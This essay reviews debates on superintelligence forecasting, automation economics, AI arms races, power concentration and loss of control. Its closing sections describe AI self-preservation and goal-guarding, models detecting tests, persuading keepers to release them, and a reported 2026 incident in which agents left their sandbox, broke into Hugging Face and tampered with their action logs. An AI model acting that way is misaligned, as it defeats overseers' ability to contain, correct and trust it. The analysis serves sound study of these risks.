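In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" in the guide. They add that its predictions about social effects mostly got even the direction wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record is only weak evidence that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects, but many AI tests have clear scores, while social effects depend on how millions of people respond.

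Past warnings are also hard to judge because people act on them. *The error of futurism* (2003), an article on computer ethics, uses the Y2K bug to illustrate the problems of accurate prediction, and argues that prediction should play a much smaller part in people's thinking. Many experts had feared that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Little went wrong, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the outcome does not show that the danger was imaginary.

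### Speculative ethics

The philosopher Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to sentences that begin by supposing a technology may become possible and end with a consequence that people must deal with now. One such sentence, for instance, would say that if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, society must prepare for an age of global abundance. Nordmann argues that by the end of the sentence the possibility is treated as fact, and an imagined future "overwhelms the present".

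Nordmann thinks such reasoning wastes ethical concern, which he regards as scarce. Researchers who debate the economics of universal abundance have less time for existing problems, such as whether tiny manufactured particles are poisonous. He also complains that forecasters confuse what the laws of nature allow with what people can build. Nordmann and Rip repeated the warning against speculative ethics two years later in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009).

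Nordmann accepts some conditional statements, such as the warning that the sea may cover much of the Netherlands if current warming continues. People who hear this usually ask whether the warming will continue and how to stop it, and both questions concern evidence available now. He wants people to ask just as early whether a proposed technology has any realistic prospect.

Events since 2007 support Nordmann in one case and count against him in another. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, so a detailed plan for an economy of abundance would have been of little use so far. But he also criticised the claim that if machines act more independently, governments will have to change criminal law to hold the machines responsible. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so courts and legislatures do need to decide who is responsible for the harm these agents cause, even if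 it is always a person. In 2007 the two questions looked equally remote, and Nordmann offered no reliable way to tell which one would soon matter.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann with a cost-benefit argument. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion. A research programme that costs $100 million and cuts the risk by a tenth would save $1 billion on average, ten times what it costs.

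Roache's argument is sound, but it does not justify every speculation. If the same programme started so early that it cut the risk by only a thousandth, it would save $10 million on average, which is less than half its budget. Anyone can also imagine a terrible outcome and assign it a small probability such as 1%, so the calculation needs independent evidence that the danger is possible and that early work would reduce it.

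The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a position between the two. He thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies, as long as those who speculate make clear how much anyone knows. He would call such work exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. His approach would prevent some of the confusion Nordmann describes, because readers would not mistake a thought experiment for a forecast. But it doesn't settle how much time and money speculation deserves.

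Fuller returned to the subject in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), accusing Bostrom of underrating people's ability to adapt. He admires the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who imagined that a nuclear war had already happened and asked how society could carry on. Fuller would prepare for unknown dangers in the same way, by supposing that some have already happened. This approach is an alternative to precise prediction but requires even more speculation than Bostrom's.

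Fuller also observes that people often come to want the kind of world they think is most likely, and that a later generation may welcome changes its grandparents would have hated. He admits that this may not hold for people who do not survive the change. The ability to adapt is therefore a good reason to doubt that every disruption will be a disaster, but it offers no protection against a disruption that nobody survives.

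### Who benefits from the forecasts

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that predictions of superintelligence serve the people who make them. He points out that the loudest warnings come from companies trying to build the technology. If superintelligence is both inevitable and dangerous, these companies can present themselves as its responsible guardians, attract enormous investment and treat ordinary regulation as trivial. Meanwhile, he argues, politicians pay less attention to people already harmed by existing systems, such as warehouse workers under constant electronic surveillance.

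He finds the usual forecast of five to twenty years convenient because it is near enough to justify investment now but too far away for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. Researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century. He also thinks the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, because they draw money and talented people to whatever seems to be the future and away from other approaches to AI.

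Good evidence suggests that politicians find the idea of superintelligence useful. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and proposed using that name for the most advanced AI. The phrase presented an uncertain scientific prospect as a race between countries and implied that any government that slowed down would lose.

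But a forecast isn't false just because someone benefits from it. A roofer profits from telling a homeowner that the roof leaks, and the homeowner can check the ceiling. The idea of superintelligence is also older than the companies that now benefit from it. O'Sullivan himself traces it to the 1950s and 1960s, and he objects mainly to what happened once it entered politics and business. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, traces today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s and calls their survival a scandal. Good's 1965 paper shows that the central argument is older, and an origin in fiction would not refute it anyway.

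The claim that forecasts fulfil themselves also makes those forecasts harder to dismiss. If predictions of superintelligence attract enough money to build it, they will have been correct, however self-interested they were. O'Sullivan's argument works better against the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, because companies choose to build these systems, investors choose to fund them, and governments could tax, restrict or redirect the work.

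People can also favour a forecast of slow change out of self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can be kept under control without drastic new policies. A company that wanted to avoid strict regulation could quote them as readily as it could quote Bostrom.

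## Work, growth and who gains

Economists usually count machines as capital, along with buildings and tools, and only people's work as labour. If general-purpose machines came to count as labour too, as Bostrom suggested, one of the things that keeps wages up would disappear. A company can order another excavator within months, but it takes about two decades to raise and train a driver. Every excavator has needed a driver, so buying more machines has meant hiring more people. An excavator that drives itself needs no driver, and its owner can copy the driving program for next to nothing.

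### A formula for copied labour

A review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which the two economists revised in 2025, brings the main models together. It starts from two regularities of industrial economies: output per person grows at a fairly steady rate, and workers receive a fairly steady share of all income. Both would end if machines could do everything that workers do. In the simplest case,

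output = A × machines + B × workers

where A is what one machine produces in a year and B is what one worker produces. Machines can build more machines, so their number grows along with output, while the number of workers hardly changes.

Suppose workers produce 60 units a year and machines produce 40, and the number of machines doubles every three years. After 15 years the machines produce 1,280 units and the workers still produce 60. The workers' share of income has fallen from 60% to about 4.5%, although nobody's pay has been cut. In most of the models the workers' share would collapse in this way, but the models differ on what would happen to pay.

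### Why the models disagree about wages

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which computers can do human jobs. At first they do only a few jobs and make human workers more productive, so wages rise. Once machines can do most jobs more cheaply than people, wages depend on the cost of a machine. Hanson assumed that computer prices would keep halving every two years. With other assumptions that he considered conservative, world economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, while wages fall as fast as computer prices. A $50,000 salary would shrink to about $1,600 within ten years.

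Hanson defended such fast growth by citing his own projection from historical data, in which the economy would most likely begin to double every one to two years around 2025. He warned that the projection was very uncertain, and it has not come true. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year, and so doubles about every 23 years. In the version of his model where technology improves with experience, reducing the share of output that depends on human labour from 25% to 24.1% cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. This extreme sensitivity is a good reason not to take any particular growth rate from the model too seriously.

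William Nordhaus, another economist, reached nearly the opposite result for wages. As Trammell and Korinek explain, he considered machines that are close but imperfect substitutes for workers. People can then still contribute a little that machines can't, and that contribution becomes more valuable as machines multiply. For example, if output grows a hundredfold while the workers' share falls from 60% to 2%, total wages still more than triple.

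Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, though those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose.

Natural resources complicate the comparison, because a country can build more equipment but can't make more land. These are Trammell and Korinek's long-run results if inventors concentrate on improving machines:

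| Machines and people | Is land scarce? | Workers' share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | No | Falls towards zero | Stagnate |
| Close but imperfect substitutes | No | Falls towards zero | Rise rapidly |
| Perfect substitutes | Yes | Falls towards zero | Fall towards zero |
| Close but imperfect substitutes | Yes | Falls towards zero | May rise or fall |

The last row is more hopeful than it looks. The standard measure of substitutability is the elasticity of substitution, roughly the percentage by which the ratio of machines to workers rises when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. If land and other resources earn 5% of income, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages keep rising unless this elasticity is above 20, so machines would have to be almost perfect replacements for workers before land scarcity pushed wages down. Current estimates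 put the elasticity at no more than about 1, but nobody can measure it for machines that don't exist yet.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo argues that workers' total earnings cannot fall if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He imagines some workers moving to a zone without advanced AI and producing exactly what they produced before. Since they could always do that, a competitive economy must pay workers in total at least as much as they earned originally. But people in the zone would also need farmland, energy and housing. If demand from AI has raised the price of land, they might not be able to afford their old way of life. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails in this case, though he expects AI to make land and energy more plentiful too.

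Investors can also lower wages by changing what they buy. If a dollar spent on robots earns more than a dollar spent on trucks for human drivers, investors will stop replacing the trucks, and drivers with old trucks deliver less. Trammell and Korinek call technological progress that has this effect "labor-depleting". It can reduce pay even when land is plentiful.

### The last tenth of the work

All these results assume that machines can do nearly everything. Until they can, the tasks they can't do limit the overall speedup, just as waiting for equipment limits how much a fast-thinking machine can speed up a project. Suppose 90% of the work in an economy runs 100 times faster and the other 10% does not speed up. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 10.9 days, with 0.9 for the fast part and 10 for the slow part, so the whole runs about 9.2 times faster. Even if the fast part took no time,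 the whole would run only 10 times faster. Doubling the speed of the slow part would help much more, cutting the total to 5.9 days, about 17 times faster than at the start.

Economists call the slow parts weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses them to explain why past automation never caused a growth explosion. Computer chips, for example, have improved a millionfold, but by Trammell and Korinek's figures, information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP. As chips became plentiful they became cheap, and the economy still depended on things that had improved much less.

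The blog post *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's estimates that AI would make output 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. A 4% gain spread over 14 years is less than 0.3 percentage points a year. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that its numbers may change.

Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth can speed up greatly only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, computers do matrix calculations at enormous speed, but people still decide which calculation to do. This example is a little dated, because AI agents now choose many of their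 own calculations, though people mostly still choose the research question.

Another blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts much of this reasoning but not the dates. In the fastest of Jones and Tonetti's main scenarios, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because he or she thinks automation will come earlier than they assume. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* also includes fast scenarios. In the most extreme, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, whereas several mainstream estimates are that AI will add around 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The dispute is therefore largely about when machines will be able to do the last tasks, which economic theory can't settle.

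The requirements for removing the last 10% depend on the type of work. Better AI could take over tasks that need judgment, and skilled robots could take over manual tasks. Neither would help where the law requires a human judge or people insist on a human priest. Some processes, such as concrete hardening or a crop ripening, also take a fixed time regardless of who is in charge.

Restrepo argues that not all of this work would hold the economy back. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as live entertainment, which people value but which the economy can grow without. If the last tenth of work is theatre, people can keep acting while the economy grows, but if it is repairing power lines, the value of repairs rises until it is worth building a machine to do them. He concludes that machines would eventually do at least part of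 every kind of bottleneck work.

New kinds of work might keep people ahead of machines for a while. Hardly anyone a century ago could have imagined web developers or data scientists, and a list of today's tasks will likewise miss future jobs. But as Trammell and Korinek point out, people have a limited set of underlying abilities. A machine that had them all could learn the new jobs too.

The world may have enough computing power to do every worker's mental work in less than a decade. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That number was doubling every ten months. At that rate, it would match the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers in 2033. If the brain does 100 times as much computing as they assumed, the date moves to about 2038. The software does not exist yet,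 and chips alone can't do physical work such as repairing power lines.

Wages could rise sharply just before machines can do all work. If 100 people are divided equally among ten essential tasks and machines take over nine of them, all 100 people can work on the tenth, and output can grow tenfold. Each person's work is then worth up to ten times as much as before. When machines can do the tenth task too, pay falls to what the machines cost. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages also rise and then fall as automation approaches 100%. The ten-task example assumes that everyone can learn the tenth task. If it takes rare skills, the few people who have them would get most of the increase.

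### What molecular manufacturing would leave scarce

Molecular manufacturing, if it works, would greatly increase A in the formula above, because A also measures how quickly machines can build more machines. Factories that copied themselves in days would make tools, vehicles and computers extremely cheap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions the hope that material abundance could give everyone "a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy".

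Cheap manufactured goods alone would not give ordinary households a billionaire's standard of living. If a household spends a quarter of its income on manufactured goods and they become free, it can buy a third more of everything else. Molecular manufacturing would also have to make housing, health care and other services cheap, which would require machines that could provide the services as well as make the equipment.

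Energy would be plentiful for some time. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if energy use doubled every year, it would match that rate in a little over 12 years.

Land would become a constraint sooner where people most want to live. In Trammell and Korinek's model, if technology improves by 1% a year and land and other resources earn 5% of income, full automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5% to 20% a year. If resources earned 20% of income, growth would be only 5%. Their share could well rise as everything else became cheap. In the extreme case, where nothing can replace land, almost all income eventually goes to landowners.

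Status cannot become abundant, because not everyone can have the best view in the city. Part of what people envy about billionaires is that they have what others can't, including other people's time. Hanson suggests that being served by a human might carry prestige even if a machine could do the job just as well. If demand for human service kept 5% of output for human workers, the economy in his model would double every 27 months instead of every 18, but wages would rise with output instead of collapsing.

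### Employment at the end of 2026

American employment figures show little sign of mass replacement. Unemployment was 4.0% in late 2026, which is low by historical standards.

Goldman Sachs has counted a total of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI, while American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a single month. The count is a poor measure of AI's effect because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and because it excludes companies that stop hiring without laying anyone off.

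Call centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its peak, according to the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Chatbots may be part of the reason, since they can answer many routine questions, but the total alone doesn't show how much of the decline, if any, is due to them rather than to better websites or a change in demand.

None of these figures can confirm a claim about superintelligence, because no superintelligence exists and jobs can disappear without one. Automatic exchanges, which had no general intelligence, replaced most telephone operators in the twentieth century. The figures can't refute such a claim either, because in many of the models partial automation raises wages and people stay employed until machines can do almost everything. After that, pay may fall without a rise in unemployment, as in Hanson's model, where everyone who wants to work can find a job at the going wage.

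The figures would also depend on the path to full automation, and Restrepo describes two. If computing power is the limit, companies automate gradually as it becomes cheaper, and workers have time to move to other work. If the limit is knowing how to automate a job, a single advance can suddenly cut the pay of everyone who does that job. A small decline like that of call centres might look like the gradual path, but would not rule out a sudden change in another occupation.

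Nordhaus proposed better indicators. Before machines transform the economy, productivity should grow faster, capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers should make up much more of the capital stock. Trammell and Korinek report that updating his analysis to 2025 does not change his conclusion that no such transformation is under way. They also found little evidence of an explosion in the production of robots and computer equipment. This counts against a boom in physical production having already begun, but it has much less bearing on a feedback loop inside AI companies, which could run for some time before affecting national statistics. As Trammell and Korinek acknowledge, that theory predicts very little warning, which also makes it hard to test.

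### Rakesh Kapoor's objection and the question of ownership

Growth does not guarantee that everyone gains. Rakesh Kapoor, one of the five commentators in *Futures*, raised this problem in 2003. (He is not Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.) In a passage Bostrom quotes, he called AI "value-less and soul-less" and asked whether it would help the poorer half of the world. He mentioned the 1.2 billion people then living on less than a dollar a day, along with climate change, damaged ecosystems and war.

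Bostrom replied that this set "a very high standard" for a new technology, and that AI could be hugely valuable if it helped even slightly with one of these problems. He added that hardly any technology, except possibly molecular manufacturing, had a better chance than superintelligence of solving them all. He agreed with Kapoor that the world's inequalities were tragic.

Bostrom's reply is a convincing answer to the demand that AI solve everything, because a technology can be valuable without doing that, as penicillin was. But Kapoor's question can also mean whether the benefits would reach the poor, and Bostrom did not explain how they would. Cheap medicines and better crops might reach them much as vaccines and mobile phones did. Income is a harder problem, because most poor people have little to sell except their labour. Call centres let Filipinos sell their labour to richer countries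 without leaving home. A machine that did the same work for less would take away that opportunity, even if it made the world much richer overall.

Ownership could matter more than wages. In Hanson's model, people can become much richer while wages collapse if they keep a constant share of the world's capital. Someone who receives $100 a year from investments and reinvests enough to keep the same share would receive about $9,000 a year after a decade, while the $50,000 salary would fall to $1,600. Hanson compares workers to horses, which carriages made more useful and cars then replaced. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them, but many own almost nothing. Trammell and Korinek cite research showing that people who live mainly on wages save less of their income than those who live mainly on capital, so automation could concentrate ownership further.

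In a fast-growing economy, a small tax could replace lost wages. Suppose output rises from 100 to 1,000 while total wages fall from 60 to 20. A tax of about 4% on the owners' income of 980 would make up the lost 40. Keeping the workers' share at 60% of output would take a tax of about 59%. Preventing poverty would therefore require a far smaller tax than preserving today's distribution of income. People who agree on the economics can still disagree about which goal a government owes its citizens.

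Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. A tax on capital might drive data centres abroad or discourage people from building them. A tax on land value would avoid this problem because land can't move, and would raise more as land values rose. Public ownership of computing power would give citizens an income without yearly debates over tax rates, but the government would have to buy or build the computers and might manage them badly.

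Governments could also encourage the development of machines that help workers instead of replacing them. Trammell and Korinek think this would be very inefficient and therefore hard to keep up permanently. Slower adoption is another possibility. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a model by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption can be best for society when the harms are uncertain and the adopters don't bear all of them. A delay would give workers time to retrain and governments time to set up new taxes, but it would postpone the medicines and cheap goods.

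These policies are easiest for countries that have the machines. The United States could tax American data centres and send every American a cheque. A country whose main export was cheap labour might have few data centres to tax and no vote on how other countries spent their tax revenue. To avoid depending on foreign aid, it could buy shares in AI companies while it still had export earnings, or negotiate for part of the revenue in return for minerals or market access.

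## Power, weapons and loss of control

Governments can tax data centres and bargain over the proceeds only as long as nobody is strong enough to ignore them. Bostrom and others think superintelligence could make someone or something that strong. People often treat three claims as one: that a state or company with a lead in AI could come to dominate the world permanently, that superintelligence or molecular manufacturing would produce devastating new weapons, and that people could lose control to the machines themselves. Each could be true without the others. For example, a dictator could use AI to dominate the world without losing control of it, and a machine that could talk people into obeying it would not need new weapons.

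### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and to control major matters such as taxes and territory. The United Nations is not a singleton, because it cannot tax anyone or force a great power to obey.

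A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom even counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. He thought a good singleton could solve problems that separate states cannot. For example, if two countries both wanted to spend less on weapons but neither dared to cut first, a singleton could make both of them cut.

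A bad singleton would be much worse than a bad government. Today a badly run country may lose people to emigration, fall behind its neighbours or copy what works elsewhere. None of these corrections would be possible without other countries. Bostrom adds that a singleton might be able to use surveillance and mind control to stop every internal challenge, in which case it could last forever.

Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have gone from living in bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. This trend is weaker evidence than it seems. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. His better argument is that one group might get so far ahead in AI or nanotechnology that it could stop everyone else from catching up.

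### How a small lead could become decisive

A decisive advantage is a lead big enough for its holder to overcome all rivals. Nobody has one in AI today. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that the best openly available models are only four months behind the best closed ones, though companies also have stronger unreleased models.

A four-month lead could matter far more if machines greatly sped up AI research. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times as fast, and the same happens to its rival four months later. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. The rival is still four months behind, but the gap between their systems is ten times as wide. The gap stays that wide until the leader's progress slows, and then closes within about four months. The leader would therefore have limited time to turn better AI into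 lasting power.

Chan and colleagues think a state might manage this in military research or operations, for instance in cyberspace. Cyberattacks are the most plausible route because software can carry out most of an attack. If the leader could secretly sabotage research in a rival's data centres, the rival might never catch up.

Nuclear weapons are a much harder obstacle. If a country keeps 300 warheads on submarines and mobile launchers, an attacker that destroyed 99% of them would still face three, enough to destroy three cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could find all the submarines and launchers, or design a missile defence that stops every missile. Faster thinking would help with the search, but somebody would still have to build the sensors and interceptors. The political scientist James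 Fearon, whom the paper cites, argues that the defender could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Other sceptics think spies would soon wipe out any lead. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, and spies helped the Soviet Union build one sooner. AI could be even easier to steal, since a thief who copies the right file needs only enough computers to run the system. However, the United States could not have ended the Soviet programme without a major war. A country with superhuman hackers might be able to end a rival's AI programme without killing anyone, so it would have less reason to hold back.

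A company would face an additional obstacle, because its data centres are on some government's territory, where the police can switch them off. To dominate a country, it would have to win over the officials in charge, or become indispensable to them, before they saw it as a threat.

These objections make a decisive advantage doubtful as long as several powers have good AI, secure nuclear forces and competent spies. The objections are weaker if molecular manufacturing works, because the leader could then build new equipment almost as fast as it could design it.

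### Why states might race anyway

Believing in a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if the belief is false. States have started wars to stop a rival from becoming too strong. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both expect to win a war. A government might also let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for fear of responding too slowly. The Soviet "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions is a precedent.

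Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to expect restraint. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not end a rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already dispute its status.

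Racing could also make governments less careful. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. It compares this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

An invented example shows how reasonable officials could reach that conclusion. Suppose a country thinks that losing the race would be as bad as losing control of AI, and estimates the risks as follows:

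| Who races | Chance that AI escapes control | Chance of losing to the rival if it doesn't | Chance of one disaster or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 50% | 52.5% |
| Only this country | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Only the rival | 20% | 70% | 76% |
| Both | 20% | 50% | 60% |

Whatever the rival does, this country reduces its total risk by racing. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

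The result changes if officials think losing control would be twice as bad as losing to the rival. A country should still race if its rival does, but it now does better to hold back if the rival holds back. The outcome depends mainly on what each government believes about the other. Rendall and colleagues say China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

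The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety. This would be true if the lead were secure and the government wanted to use it that way, but Rendall and colleagues doubt both conditions. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become dictator of the United States.

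They recommend that countries share research on AI safety, because nobody gains if a rival loses control of its machines. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing is much easier to agree on than a ban, which would require inspections, but countries would still want to get ahead of each other.

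### Checks on power inside a country

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, head of government. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up within a week. The rebels had soldiers, but they could not run the country without the cooperation of workers and officials who opposed them.

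A ruler with enough capable machines would not need that cooperation. Robots could replace the strikers and software could replace the civil servants, and neither would have to agree with the ruler's aims. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose support anyone needs to seize power. They also think somebody with secret access to the best AI might use it to persuade particular officials. Strikers and officials could still resist if machines had replaced only soldiers, so the danger is greatest when machines can do all three kinds of work.

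Countries that depend on oil offer a partial comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that governments funded by AI companies, like those funded by oil, would have little reason to look after their citizens. It adds that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers spend much of the oil money on their citizens but give them little say in government. These two countries are better evidence that people can lose political influence than that they would become poor. Norway also earns a lot from oil but has remained a democracy. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that safeguards work best if countries establish them before they need them.

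Machines could also strengthen the checks on power. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law, and giving legislatures, courts and citizens' groups good AI of their own. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But soldiers decide separately whether to obey, whereas if the ruler's engineers secretly removed a program's rule against illegal orders, every copy would obey at once. Inspections by people who don't answer to the ruler would therefore matter as much as the rule itself.

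### Grey goo

In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom described two ways molecular machines could cause a catastrophe. One was an accident in which tiny machines that copy themselves escape and turn all living things into more machines, a possibility known as "grey goo".

Bostrom imagined replicators that would be better catalysts than any in nature. They would start reactions in living matter that release energy but don't begin on their own, and use that energy to copy themselves. Similarly, wood can sit in air for years without burning, because something must first supply enough heat to start the reaction. Once it burns, it releases enough heat to ignite the next piece of wood.

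Many people came to associate nanotechnology mainly with this scenario, to Drexler's regret. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarises *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix. They argue that molecular manufacturing doesn't require anything like a free-living replicator, and that a desktop factory with "no more mobility than a desktop printer" would be simpler and more efficient.

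Such factories could still multiply quickly, but each would depend on people or other machines for purified chemicals, electricity and instructions. A microscopic replicator in the wild would have to find its own materials in soil or leaves, extract energy from them and carry a full set of instructions. A manufacturer would have no use for these abilities.

This argument is convincing about accidents, because nobody is likely to build a runaway replicator by mistake if doing so takes years of difficult engineering with no commercial purpose. It is less convincing about malice, since programmers write computer viruses even though these are of no use to the people whose machines they infect. Drexler accepts that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. He relies partly on the difficulty of building one, and a superintelligence might find it much less difficult.

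### Weapons that people build on purpose

Bostrom thought that the deliberate use of nanotechnology in war was "even more threatening" than an accident. He did not expect a major country to try to kill everyone, but he worried about terrorists, deranged individuals and a Cold War-like standoff in which both sides could destroy each other. In 2004 Drexler similarly thought that the main danger was what people would choose to do with the technology while competing for wealth and power.

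Molecular manufacturing could turn a trivial military lead into a decisive one, even with familiar weapons. Suppose two countries make small armed drones in factories that can double in number every week. If one country starts four weeks before the other, it will have 16 times as many factories. With ordinary factories that double every year, the same head start would give it only about 5% more. Weekly doubling would also leave governments very little time to negotiate, and inspectors would have trouble finding factories that fit on a desk.

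None of this can happen unless assemblers are possible, and researchers are still very far from building one. Biological and computer weapons do not depend on assemblers. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help both attackers and defenders, but not always equally. For example, a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be given to each person. Software companies can in principle fix flaws as fast as attackers find them, but organisations that are slow to install the fixes remain exposed.

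The best reason to doubt that new weapons must lead to disaster is that technology can also be used for defence. Governments can stockpile masks and medicines before an attack, and AI might make software so secure that attackers can hardly get in. If defence improved faster than attack, even rival countries would be safer. But defenders would need money and planning, and they would have to start well before the weapons were ready.

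Bostrom concluded in 2003 that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, so that it could protect people from nanotechnology weapons. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both dangers in turn. For example, if nanotechnology had a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe and superintelligence had a 20% chance, the total risk would be 28% with nanotechnology first. The total would fall to 20% if superintelligence came first and, when it went well, removed the danger from nanotechnology.

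Bostrom inferred from this that the safest course was to develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". But care and speed may conflict. If waiting gave researchers time to halve the risk from superintelligence, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 19%, slightly less than if superintelligence were rushed. Nanotechnology has advanced much more slowly than AI, so it now gives little reason to hurry.

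### Sudden loss of control

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might be "unrivalled". It would plan better than anyone else and could invent technologies nobody else had. It might then be able to stop every attempt to interfere with its goal, by killing people, blocking them or changing their minds. He thought even a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its keepers to release it.

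If nobody could stop such a machine, its goals would determine what happened to everyone. A machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would have a reason to use the whole Earth as raw material, even if it had no hatred of people. Bostrom also worried about subtler mistakes, such as creating a world that seemed pleasant but lacked something essential to a good life. He recognised, too, that the machine's makers might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, which would lead to a dictatorship rather than a loss of control.

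Bostrom did not expect a superintelligence to correct a bad goal. Someone who cares about a friend does not want to become a person who would hurt that friend. Similarly, a machine whose goal is X will predict that changing its goal to Y would make X less likely, so it will usually keep its original goal. This makes the original goal very hard to remove, whether it is good or bad. He recommended building machines with one clearly stated top goal, so that this argument would apply.

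Developers have not written an ultimate goal into the code of trained neural networks. Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, and that advanced models can often detect when they are being tested. A network might have no single goal to protect, which weakens both sides of Bostrom's argument. Developers might find such a network easier to correct, but they also couldn't count on it to stay friendly.

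Machines with very different aims might all try to acquire money and computers and avoid being switched off, because doing so would help with almost any goal. This is a reason to expect some conflict with people, but it doesn't show how much. A machine with modest aims might find it easier to cooperate, especially if it had been trained to accept correction. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either way.

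An incident in 2026 gave some evidence of how AI systems behave when rules stand in their way. OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests that each was supposed to do in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

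The agents were trying to complete a task, and nothing in this account suggests that their goal was to take over anything. But they showed that AI systems can break out of their intended environment, cooperate against their instructions and try to hide what they did. These are some of the abilities a takeover would require. People found out and investigated, but that might not happen with more capable systems.

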